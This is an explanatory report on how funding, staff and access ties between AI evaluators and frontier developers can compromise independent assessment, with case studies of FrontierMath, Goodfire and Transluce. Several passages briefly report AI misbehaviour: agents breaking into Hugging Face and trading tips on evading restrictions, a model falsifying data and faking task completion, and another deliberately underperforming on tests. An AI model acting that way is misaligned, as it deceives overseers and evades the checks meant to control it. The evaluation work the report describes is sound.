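# Funding, staff and advisory ties between AI policy organisations and the AI developers they assess

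## Who assesses AI developers, and who pays the assessors

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. An assessor is any outside organisation that publishes judgements about these companies or their models. Some assessors test models for dangerous abilities, while others grade safety practices, propose laws or forecast how quickly the technology will advance. Many have ties to the developers, meaning recorded links through money, people, governance or access. For example, an evaluator may have hired a developer's former staff, or a think tank may depend on a donor who owns shares in a developer.

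Such ties matter partly because outsiders can seldom repeat an assessor's work. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything that bears on the safety of its models, because some of the material would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows this material to outside evaluators, who publish evidence and conclusions. Readers cannot inspect everything behind those conclusions, so they have to decide how far to trust the evaluators.

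### The organisations and what they produce

Evaluators test models or inspect a developer's safety practices. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is best known for measuring the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete on its own, based on how long they would take a skilled person. It also investigates accidents and reviews the risk reports that developers write about themselves. Apollo Research, in London, looks for signs that a model deceives its operators, and SecureBio specialises in biological dangers. Evaluators usually produce a report on one model or company, describing the tests, the access they had and the results.

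Commercial firms do similar work. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that the consultancy Accenture is one of Anthropic's evaluators and that the defence contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for its clients. Parts of the industry grew out of marketing, because developers wanted high scores on coding and mathematics tests to advertise new models. Eric Syphard, Booz Allen's head of AI, complained to Axios that many evaluations still measure only performance. They omit, for instance, how often a model creates software vulnerabilities or how much its answers vary with the prompt.

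A developer can use an evaluator's findings when it decides whether a model is safe to release. Lawmakers have begun to rely on them too. *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), a CalMatters article reprinted by Lost Coast Outpost, reports that California's governor signed two laws in September 2026, one on standards for organisations that employ evaluators and one that creates a registry of evaluators. It also cites a spring 2026 survey in which about three in four Californians wanted the government to require testing of advanced models.

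Raters compare companies. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scores how well developers manage risk. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts gives each company letter grades. Raters work largely from published documents and companies' answers to questionnaires, so they need less access than evaluators do. Their tables are easy to quote and quickly show how companies rank, even to journalists and investors who would never read a technical report.

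Policy think tanks, such as the Brookings Institution in Washington and the British research centre GovAI, write reports, briefings and proposals for rules for officials and legislators. Their work often concerns assessment itself. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), for example, examines the problem of getting useful results from the access that companies have promised to outsiders. Think tanks rarely judge individual models, but their advice on licensing or liability can raise or lower every developer's costs.

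Forecasting organisations publish dates, probabilities and scenarios for AI progress. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon surpass the people who built them. Metaculus, a forecasting website, combines the estimates of many participants. Policymakers, donors and investors use such work to judge how urgently to act, so a forecast of rapid progress may bring developers both stricter regulation and more capital.

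Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government institutes that test models and develop testing methods, and ministries use their findings. On a Lawfare podcast, Christina Knight described an AI safety institute as a government-backed scientific office and counted ten worldwide. Only one, the EU AI Office, was a regulator. The others could advise their governments about a model but had no regulatory power over its developer.

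Finally, philanthropic funders mostly make grants. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund have supported evaluators, think tanks and forecasters. Their choices help determine which assessors exist and how large they grow. A few donors, some of whom own shares in AI developers, supply much of the money.

Developers also test their own models and publish the results, usually when they release a model, and outside assessors often start from those documents. METR, for example, reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports in the year before October 2026. The developer also decides what outsiders may see beyond the public product, unless a law determines that access.

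### Three ways to pay for an assessment

The assessed company can pay, as companies pay the accountants who audit their books. This puts the cost on the business that creates the risk, and funding for assessment can grow with the industry. But the company is then a customer and may hire a different assessor next time. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind the state's two evaluator laws, told CalMatters that some evaluators feel they must watch their words because they want the companies "to let us back in". Lost Coast Outpost does not name the evaluators, so her remark is evidence of a worry but not of any altered report. The worry is about access as much as fees, since even an evaluator that charges nothing needs the company to grant it access again.

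An evaluator whose fee depends on a favourable result has a reason to supply one. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations condemned that arrangement in an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They also said that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. A fixed fee removes the reward for a favourable result, but the evaluator may still hope for another contract. The signatories therefore asked for funding that evaluators could count on even after publishing unflattering findings.

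Philanthropic funding lets assessors avoid having developers as customers. METR has said that it takes no funding from frontier developers, and a donor with no interest in the outcome could pay for work that no company would commission. But a foundation that considers AI extremely dangerous may prefer to support assessors who agree, which gives developers a reason to suspect bias against them. Some donors also have investments, and if these include shares in a developer, others have a reason to suspect bias in its favour. Grants also run out, and where there are few large donors, an assessor that loses one may struggle to find another.

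Governments can fund assessors from taxes, which frees the assessors from relying on clients or donors, and can give them legal powers that no private body has. But public funding exposes assessors to the government's own aims. In June 2025, after a change of administration, the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and changed its priorities. A government may also want its own country's companies to win. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) cites the White House's wish to keep the US lead over China as a reason a coordinated slowdown would be difficult. A public institute also has to recruit from the same small pool of specialists as the developers, usually at lower salaries.

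An assessor can also combine industry funding with government oversight. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that supervises American brokerage firms under government oversight and charges its members fees. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that by mid-September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to test advanced models before release. If developers paid into a common fund and the body assigned the evaluators, no company could choose a lenient one, but the industry would still be funding its own supervision.

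### Why the question became pressing in 2026

Until 2026, the issue mainly concerned specialists. That July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Researchers later found that OpenAI had kept quiet about an earlier episode, in which agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German programming wiki and used it to exchange tips on evading restrictions. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the company and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes these events as the background to what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did next.

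In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities and proposed three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step at once, without waiting for its rivals.

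The embedded evaluators were to check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess alignment, meaning whether a model's behaviour and aims match what its makers intend. They would examine the training process as well as the finished model. ABC News reported that this meant giving them offices, access badges and company laptops. Anthropic also promised them the right to publish without its editorial control. Amodei called the step the key to verifying any promise to slow down. A company that holds back has to know that its competitors are doing the same, so other companies' restraint might depend on what the evaluators reported.

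Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the proposal a "great idea" and said his company would follow. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter, published on September 18, welcomed the industry's calls for embedded evaluators and linked to statements by Amodei, Altman, Hassabis, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella. People from nearly every kind of assessor signed it, including some from METR, SaferAI, GovAI and the AI Futures Project, who signed in a personal capacity.

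In an earlier essay, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei wanted mandatory testing by qualified third parties and a government agency that could block or withdraw models posing unacceptable risk. The September pledge let embedded evaluators inspect, report and publish, but gave them no comparable power to stop a release. Amodei cited bank supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent for these evaluators, but critics challenged the comparison because bank supervisors act for the state.

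Critics attacked the evaluators themselves within days. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that METR was not, because it was too close to Anthropic, had too few staff and held no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives also thought the existing safety and benchmarking groups were too closely tied to the leading companies. Critics singled out people at METR for their links to developers and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated AI as a serious danger. AI companies and safety officials replied that the research community had always been small and close-knit, and that people who had worked at frontier developers were well suited to judging what models can do.

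The Trump administration preferred the industry to regulate itself. On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now includes Musk's AI business) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The voluntary accord provides for internal controls, internal and external audits and board oversight, and the White House was considering making it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. On October 4, President Trump announced an AI task force to be headed by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*).

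Companies then began to choose their assessors. On October 15 Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access, and named SecureBio and Accenture as further evaluators. In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier, despite Amodei's appeal. Amodei proposed principles for legislation that same month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

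On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of partners but argued that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the arrangement as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, which Mowshowitz considered a weaker standard.

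The accord set no dates, but the task force and the six companies agreed on some at a meeting on December 3 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, published in The Jerusalem Post). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and to announce how it will introduce technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies also "aim" to have an independent committee of the board review compliance by then. They had four weeks to choose an auditor, but there is no deadline for the auditor to finish the work, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

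## What independence means and how a tie can weaken it

An external auditor is not necessarily independent of the company it audits. It may hope for another contract, or its staff may want to work for the company later. Philosophers, lawyers and medical ethicists have studied such situations for decades. Most of them write about conflicts of interest, which affect a person or organisation making a judgement, though some write about dependence corruption, in which a whole institution comes to rely on the wrong supporters.

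### Conflict of interest

In *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, the political philosopher Dennis Thompson (2009) defined a conflict of interest as circumstances that people reasonably believe to create a substantial risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement of a primary one. The primary interest is the purpose of the activity. For a doctor it is the patient's welfare, and for an AI assessor it is a sound judgement about a developer or a model. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends. Most are legitimate, and they become objectionable only when they outweigh the primary interest. Rules concentrate on money because it is easier to measure than friendship or ambition, though Thompson did not think it more corrupting.

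On this definition, an evaluator whose largest donor owns shares in Anthropic has a conflict of interest when it tests an Anthropic model, even if its report is entirely correct. If the donor's wishes changed the report, Thompson would call that a different and worse offence, such as scientific misconduct.

The philosopher Michael Davis put more weight on the people who rely on a judgement. The book *Conflict of Interest* quotes his definition, in which an interest tends to interfere with the proper exercise of someone's judgement "in another's behalf". In his commentary on the ethics case *Taking a Position of Influence*, Davis explained that an engineer can fail in competence or in independence. She fails in independence if pressures, loyalties or commitments make her less likely than usual to do the job as a competent colleague would.

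Davis's wording is awkward to apply to AI evaluators, because their client is the developer that hires them rather than the public that reads their reports. Thompson's definition avoids this problem by starting from the purpose of the work. Under a combination of the two definitions, an assessor has a conflict of interest if a secondary interest could distort a judgement that others rely on, whether or not it does.

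Scholars disagree about how broadly to define a conflict of interest. The legal scholar Marc Rodwin, in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine*, held that the term had long had a clear, agreed meaning in law and public policy. Schwab (2019), in *Defining Conflicts of Interest in Terms of Judgment*, found that a clear definition was still elusive and proposed a very broad one, based on threats to good judgement. The disagreement matters for assessors who share a developer's beliefs but take none of its money.

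Conflicts also vary in severity, which Thompson assessed by how likely the secondary interest is to influence the judgement and how much harm would follow. Influence is more likely when the interest is large relative to a person's income or an organisation's budget, when the relationship is long and close, and when the assessor has a lot of discretion. A seat on a developer's board is therefore worse than a single grant. A rater who awards grades by overall judgement has more room for bias than a technician who runs a fixed test. The potential harm grows with the number of people affected, and shrinks if someone without the same conflict can review the decision.

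### Dependence corruption

In *Institutional Corruptions*, the law professor Lawrence Lessig (2013) imagined a country called Lesterland, where candidates for office must first do well in an election in which only people named Lester can vote. Everyone can vote in the second election, so the public makes the final choice, but candidates have good reason to please the Lesters and preserve their privilege. Lessig argued that campaign donors, a tiny share of the population, have the same role in the United States. The country's founders meant Congress to be "dependent upon the People alone", but it now depends on its funders too. Lessig called this dependence corruption, even when it involves no bribes or bad motives.

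On this view, independence means depending on the right thing. An independent judge still has to follow the law and, by analogy, an independent evaluator has to follow the evidence. If the evaluator also needs a developer's permission to see the next model, it depends on the developer too, which may conflict with following the evidence. Lesterland suggests a further danger, which is that evaluators relying on voluntary access may avoid criticising the voluntary system, even if they are frank about particular models.

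*Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, an essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, reports that unnamed insiders said they could not criticise AI companies in public without losing access to the models. The essay does not identify any finding that an evaluator suppressed, and it recommends ControlAI to donors as a better use of their money.

Thompson doubted that dependence was the right test. Lobbyists can gain influence over politicians who do not depend on them, and calling a dependence improper usually requires knowing what the institution is for and how it ought to work. Lessig replied that in a case like Lesterland the conflict is obvious without that knowledge. It is less obvious in AI evaluation, where some dependence is unavoidable because evaluators can examine a secret model only through the company that holds it. Thompson (2018), in *Theories of Institutional Corruption*,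 pointed out that institutions need the support that compromises them, so reformers have to find that support elsewhere. An auditing firm, for example, needs fees but should not get them all from one company it audits.

### Independent, fair and right

An assessor is independent in fact if it is free from influences that would change its findings. It is independent in appearance if a reasonable, informed outsider would conclude from its known ties that it is free from such influences. People often call an assessor independent when they mean that it is impartial, not favouring any party or result, or that it is accurate, with findings that match the facts. An assessor can have any of these qualities and lack another.

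Government institutes from several countries, led by Singapore and Britain, tested AI agents together in July 2025. They did not need a developer's approval for their conclusions, but their automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, according to Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* Independence from developers did not make the scores accurate. An evaluator that is paid only if it clears a model lacks that independence, but its verdict will be accurate whenever the model is safe.

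Being independent is different from looking independent and from being impartial. A researcher who is secretly negotiating for a job at a developer looks independent but may not be, and readers may wrongly doubt the independence of a former employee who kept no shares and would publish any finding. An evaluator funded by one of the companies it assesses can still be impartial if it applies the same tests and thresholds to all of them. A rater with no ties may be biased for other reasons, such as a dislike of the industry that leads it to mark every company down.

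An assessor can have opinions and still be impartial. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) ask only that an evaluator's values and views about AI not determine the findings in advance.

Thompson opposed rules against "even the appearance of a conflict of interest". He thought every conflict is a matter of appearance, because outsiders cannot see motives. He also thought a loose rule lets uninformed people raise suspicions about proper conduct. Davis disagreed, arguing that a false appearance could damage cooperation as much as real wrongdoing, so a professional who cannot dispel it in time should count that damage against taking the job. Judging appearances by what a reasonable person would conclude from the known facts, as METR did with its own test in 2026, answers most of Thompson's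 objection while still taking account of the damage Davis described.

### Three conditions for independent evaluation

An evaluator needs the ability to do the work as well as freedom from pressure, so Adan and colleagues set three conditions. First, evaluators must be able to use their own judgement about methods and results, and to publish, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the infrastructure, which includes computing power, access to models, test data and funding. Second, they must be able to run the tests and repeat them. Third, they need enough institutional continuity to keep assessing models as they change. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard of December 2025, covers the conditions of a single evaluation, whereas Adan and colleagues' framework also covers what happens before and after it.

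Adan and colleagues applied the framework to twelve African evaluation projects. Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for the July 2025 exercise, and its staff co-authored the report. But no document shows that it ran a model, so it may have been unable to repeat the tests it helped to design. The teams behind Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench, three sets of tests in African languages, designed and published their own work but relied on temporary credits from technology providers, and Adan and colleagues rated their independence as partial. Only Sunbird AI in Uganda and the SAfriSenti team in South Africa controlled both the design and the resources, and only they received a high rating, though neither had secured computing power beyond its current project.

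The paper acknowledges that this pattern follows partly from its definitions, which count the ability to run tests as part of independence. Twelve cases are also too few for statistical analysis. Still, control over test design alone never raised a project's rating above "partial".

The study treats a philanthropic grant as being under the evaluator's control, because the donor cannot withdraw it at will during the funded period, and treats credits from a provider as only partly so. This choice matters a great deal for assessors in rich countries. It makes sense if the worry is that someone will stop a test halfway. But an evaluator may want another grant from a donor that owns shares in a developer. The evaluator could then meet the study's standard for control of resources and still have a serious conflict of interest in Thompson's sense. An embedded evaluator, by contrast, may see more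 than any other outsider and be free to publish, but it lacks continuity if the developer can end its access.

### The argument from ties to distrust

Critics of tied assessors usually rely on an argument with four steps:

1. A tie gives the assessor a stake in the result.
2. A stake can shift judgement without any intent to mislead.
3. Readers cannot check the judgement for themselves.
4. Readers should therefore give it less weight.

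Some ties give an assessor hardly any stake in the outcome. Fung and Thompson, writing about public officials, warned that rules can miss dangerous conflicts and catch harmless ones. Harvard's Ash Center recounts their example of an economist who was not allowed to work on student-loan policy because she had a student loan, like tens of millions of other Americans. If an interest that common disqualifies people, few experts will be left. Conflicts vary in severity, so critics should say what the assessor stands to gain or lose. A job someone left ten years ago may count for little. But an assessor who owns no shares can still have a conflict, because people also care about careers and friends. The US Office of Research Integrity says non-financial conflicts permeate academic research.

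The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* points to social science research suggesting that even small gifts can influence decisions, and that people may be unaware of it. Professionals accused of a conflict often answer that they would never let it affect them, but even those with good reputations may not notice when it does. Trying to correct for bias does not solve the problem because, Davis argued, even the person with the conflict cannot know whose interest he will serve. Davis described a professor who sits on a grant committee and has also applied for one of its grants. The professor may judge competing proposals too harshly, or he may "bend over backward to be fair" and judge them too kindly.

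Strict methods can limit the bias that a tie may introduce. A fixed test with an automatic score leaves little room for it, but someone still has to choose the test, decide when to stop looking for problems and describe an ambiguous result. Kalkar and colleagues note that bias can affect what experts notice and which evidence they pursue, and that forensic science developed safeguards because good intentions and expertise were not enough.

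Assessors can also ask readers to judge the work and ignore the ties. Thompson answered that many of the people affected can't judge it, and that others may be able to only after the damage is done. AI developers make this harder by keeping some of the evidence secret. Even METR, Apollo Research and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation lack the time and access that rigorous testing needs, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, and ordinary readers have far less. Some assessors' work is easier to judge than others'. Anyone can compare a rater's grades with the public documents behind them, and a forecast can be scored once its date has passed. The work of embedded evaluators is the hardest to judge, because their best evidence is confidential.

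Defenders of the present arrangements resist this conclusion more than any other. A commenter on *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* called such reasoning guilt by association and wanted critics to point to specific bad decisions. Expertise is also scarce. An article in Fortune (2026) supporting the FRONTIER Act, a US bill to require independent verification, acknowledged that most expertise in the safety of advanced AI is inside the companies. Readers who ignore everyone with a tie to a developer may have to rely on people who know much less.

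A report from a tied evaluator can deserve less weight and still be informative, as some invented figures show. Suppose an untied evaluator clears 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones. A reader who initially thought a model was equally likely to be safe or unsafe should be about 82% confident that it is safe if the evaluator clears it. Now suppose a tied evaluator is more lenient, and clears 95% of safe models and 40% of unsafe ones. If it clears the model, the same reader should be about 70% confident that the model is safe, which is still well above 50%. If the lenient evaluator fails the model, the reader should be about 92% confident that it is unsafe, compared with 89% for the untied evaluator, because a lenient evaluator rarely fails a safe model.

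Nobody knows the real figures for any AI assessor. Thompson wrote in 2009 that there was no systematic evidence on how the size of a payment relates to the risk of bias. The argument therefore justifies some discount when a tie carries a real stake and the evidence is secret, but readers cannot use it to work out how large the discount should be.

### Four difficult cases

A rater that takes money from a developer and then gives that developer a poor grade still has a conflict of interest, because the conflict lies in the funding, whatever the grade. If the money tends to make the rater lenient, the poor grade is especially credible, as in the example above. But people may suspect the rater of showing off its independence. Thompson mentioned a professor with close ties to industry whose criticisms of industry might be discounted for that reason. The grade could even be too lenient, if the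 developer deserved a worse one. A harsh score is evidence against simple favouritism, but it does not establish that the rater is independent.

**A developer's rival funds the assessor.** The assessor takes no money from the company it is judging, but it still has a conflict of interest. The likely bias is towards harshness, as with Davis's professor and the competing proposals. Adan and colleagues' definition covers this case because it rules out undue influence from funders as well as from the developer. The Uhura project is a mild real example. It tested models from both OpenAI and Anthropic using free credits from OpenAI, and several of its authors were affiliated with a model provider. Nothing suggests that this changed the results, but a policy of refusing money only from the company under assessment would not rule out this kind of tie. For a rater that ranks companies against each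 other, money from any developer is a problem.

**The assessor shares the developer's worldview but takes no money from the developer.** The definitions differ on this case. Thompson's examples of secondary interests do not include beliefs, but the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Conflict of interest* lists ideological interests. The case passes Lessig's test because the assessor does not depend on the developer. Davis mentioned loyalties and commitments, but he compared the professional with a competent colleague, and that comparison will not reveal any blind spot that the whole profession shares.

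Researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology, whom Kalkar and colleagues quote, warned of an ideological "monoculture" in AI, because evaluators and developers' staff often share social networks and ideas about risk. Some also come through the same programmes. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* lists both Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute among its alumni's destinations. The ControlAI adviser argued that people from the same culture will care about the same failures and test for the same things.

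Critics disagree about what the shared blind spot is, though. The ControlAI adviser complained that evaluators avoid talking about human extinction and let companies carry on until someone proves a particular model dangerous. Kalkar and colleagues complained that a focus on catastrophe follows the developers' agenda and neglects more common harms. Some of them work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they may benefit if evaluators are given a wider remit.

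It seems best not to call a shared belief a conflict of interest unless the assessor would lose something, such as funding or a career, by giving it up. Opinions about AI are part of an expert's judgement, and an evaluator cannot dispose of them as it could shares. Shared beliefs still threaten impartiality and accuracy, because assessors who think alike tend to make the same mistakes. Disclosing payments does not reduce that risk. Commissioning assessors with different views might, although Kalkar and colleagues regard how to detect and manage ideological conflicts as an unsolved problem.

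Several leaders of Britain's taxpayer-funded AI Security Institute used to work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Public funding does not remove friendships, any shares that staff have kept, or the hope of returning to a company. The commenter who objected to guilt by association noted that American financial regulators also recruit from Wall Street, because they need people who understand finance. The ControlAI adviser agreed that hiring some senior staff from industry can be good, but objected to the combination of shared staff, personal friendships and reliance on companies for access.

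These problems need different remedies. A government can make its staff sell their shares, but that will not give the institute access to a company's unreleased models. A law that guaranteed access would solve that problem but would not change the friendships. A ban on hiring former employees would remove more of the personal ties, but it would also exclude many of the people who know how the models work, which is the kind of excess that Fung and Thompson warned about.

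## Payments, donations and free access from developers

An assessor can receive money from a developer as a fee, a research commission or an investment, or as a gift from one of the developer's employees. Developers also provide free computing power, as well as access to unreleased models that assessors can't get from anyone else. A fee is the most obvious of these ties and free access the least, but how obvious a tie is gives only a rough guide to how much influence it brings.

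### Payment for an assessment

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to compensate all of its outside assessors with money, free use of its models or both. The compensation never depends on the result, and some assessors decline it.

Even with a fixed fee, an assessor may interpret an ambiguous result favourably in the hope of another contract. The client also influences the scope of the assessment by deciding what to buy. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, the main safety question was whether a malicious user could retrain it to be dangerous in fields such as biology or hacking. OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results rather than run the retraining experiments themselves, on the grounds that few organisations beyond the major AI companies could run them. The reviewers'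 comments led to changes, and OpenAI published its reasons for rejecting some of their suggestions.

OpenAI's contracts gave it most control over publication. Excerpts that the company released required assessors to submit their work for "review and approval in writing prior to any publication or disclosure". Confidential information included the assessor's own work and the terms of the contract. OpenAI said it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpts did not limit its approval to those grounds, so their wording would have allowed it to block a report for being unfavourable.

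OpenAI pointed to reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular that had appeared after it reviewed them. Developers do allow evaluators to publish some unflattering findings. Apollo Research reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max sometimes falsified data and pretended to have finished tasks, and that a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 deliberately underperformed on tests. But published reports cannot show how much developers hold back, because readers never see a report that a developer refused to approve.

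### Commissioned research: FrontierMath

A developer that commissions research usually pays for a product, such as a dataset or a test. The developer may then own the dataset or test while the public believes it belongs to the assessor, and may have access to it that competitors lack.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, announced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024. Mathematicians wrote its hundreds of original problems, which are used to compare AI models. A typical problem would take a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest would take days. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, which earns one point or none. The problems have to stay secret because a model trained on the answers could score well without being able to solve the problems.

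OpenAI commissioned the core of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI paid for and owned 300 problems, and could see them and their solutions, except for a set that Epoch was still preparing. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. Epoch had approached several possible funders before agreeing to these terms. The technology investor Nat Friedman had paid for a pilot.

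Epoch's contract required it to get OpenAI's permission before disclosing the company's involvement. Epoch asked before the November announcement, but OpenAI did not agree until shortly before it announced its o3 model on December 20. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI's marketing featured o3's score of 25.2% on FrontierMath, against a previous best of 2.0%. At that point, Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in its paper, but it did not explain who owned the problems or who could see them until January 2025, after an online post had drawn attention to the arrangement.

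More than 60 mathematicians helped create the problems. According to the post The Decoder cites, they did not know of OpenAI's involvement even after the o3 announcement, and most believed that only Epoch would use their work. Epoch AI accepted that many of them had been unaware and that it should have been more open. Its contract did not stop it from telling them that an AI company was paying, so OpenAI's terms only partly explain why many were not told.

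Some of the mathematicians might have refused if they had known that they were helping an AI company measure its progress. Readers of the o3 score did not know that OpenAI had access to much of the benchmark, including the answers, while its competitors did not. A company with that access can test each new version of a model and keep the changes that raise the score, even if it never trains on the problems. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them. OpenAI staff said that they had downloaded the problems only after fixing the training data for o3. Outsiders could not check either statement, though both may well be true.

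Epoch's remedy was a "holdout" set of 50 problems for testing OpenAI's models and others. OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, wanted a stricter test, on problems that no one at OpenAI had seen. He also complained of muddled messages, because one Epoch official had suggested that the holdout set existed while another wrote that the team was still working on it. Romer's main objection is a good one, because withholding the solutions prevents a model from memorising them but doesn't stop a company with the questions from paying mathematicians to solve them. The holdout is therefore better evidence than the other 250 problems, but weaker than unseen problems would be.

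Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to publish such arrangements without waiting to be asked. It continued to work for OpenAI. Its *Epoch impact report 2025* describes a harder problem set, Tier 4, which OpenAI also commissioned. Epoch held back 20 of the 50 Tier 4 problems (40%), compared with a sixth of the original 300.

Anyone who looks up the scores can now read about OpenAI's funding and its exclusive access to part of the benchmark on Epoch AI's current results page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The page also records that in June 2026 Epoch addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Errors on that scale could distort comparisons between models regardless of who paid for the benchmark.

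Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more, with dates and amounts. The largest donor by far is Coefficient Giving, whose listed grants since June 2022 total about $47.8 million, including $22.7 million in October 2026. A separate list of clients and partners includes OpenAI, for the original FrontierMath benchmark and two related projects in 2026, one of them an audit of the data. Google DeepMind is listed for a joint report, model evaluations and a test of its "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath. xAI is listed for model evaluations, and Anthropic for a small pilot of a new benchmark.

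The client list shows that Epoch AI works for four frontier developers, but it gives no amounts, and Epoch may leave out work worth less than $30,000. Readers therefore cannot calculate Epoch's direct funding share, the part of its yearly revenue that comes from a developer or its employees. Epoch also discloses that it invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, as part of a diversified portfolio. It reasons that gains would give it more to spend in scenarios where its work matters most. These holdings also give Epoch a small financial interest in the AI progress it measures.

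### Investment and takeover interest: Goodfire

A developer that owns part of an assessor shares in its profits and may have a say in how it is run. A developer with no stake can also have influence if it might buy the assessor, because the assessor's founders and investors could become rich from a sale and so have a reason to keep the developer interested.

Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model as it works), has had ties to two rival developers. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, and OpenAI named it as one of its four embedded assessors in November 2026. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down because it thought it could be more valuable if it did not sell.

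These ties could bias Goodfire in opposite directions. Anthropic might gain if Goodfire found fault with OpenAI, while Goodfire's owners might gain by staying on good terms with OpenAI as a possible buyer. There is no reason to expect the two pressures to cancel out. The owners' refusal of OpenAI's offer suggests that they were not desperate for its money, but they may accept a later offer.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) uses Goodfire to argue that the AEF-1 standard is too weak, because it would make Goodfire disclose any stake Anthropic still held but would not rule out the arrangement. He contrasts this with two American heart associations' rules for their medical guideline panels, under which a panellist with ties to a company that makes a competing drug may discuss the relevant recommendations but not vote on them. He acknowledges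 that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

Goodfire's role at OpenAI also differs from an ordinary assessment. Its researchers are to help monitor and debug training, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. Such work may make models safer, and he was glad that OpenAI was getting the help. But if Goodfire later publicly assessed a training run it had helped debug, it would partly be judging its own work.

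### Donations from developers' employees: Transluce

Employees of AI companies sometimes donate to the organisations that assess their employers. Transluce is a nonprofit evaluator that investigates how models behave and builds tools for doing so. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 6% of its revenue in 2025 came from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32% from those of Anthropic employees. These donations were all unrestricted. The companies themselves gave it no revenue.

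Transluce's direct funding share was therefore 6% for OpenAI, 32% for Anthropic and 38% for the two together. Employees who donate have no contract that lets them choose a report's subject or approve its text. But Transluce would find it hard to replace almost a third of its revenue, and donors who own shares in Anthropic could lose money if a report damaged the company. On the other hand, donors may want a watchdog to be strict, especially if they are worried about their employer. The percentages do not show how many people gave, which matters because fifty small donors would be less likely to all withdraw at once than one large donor would be to withdraw.

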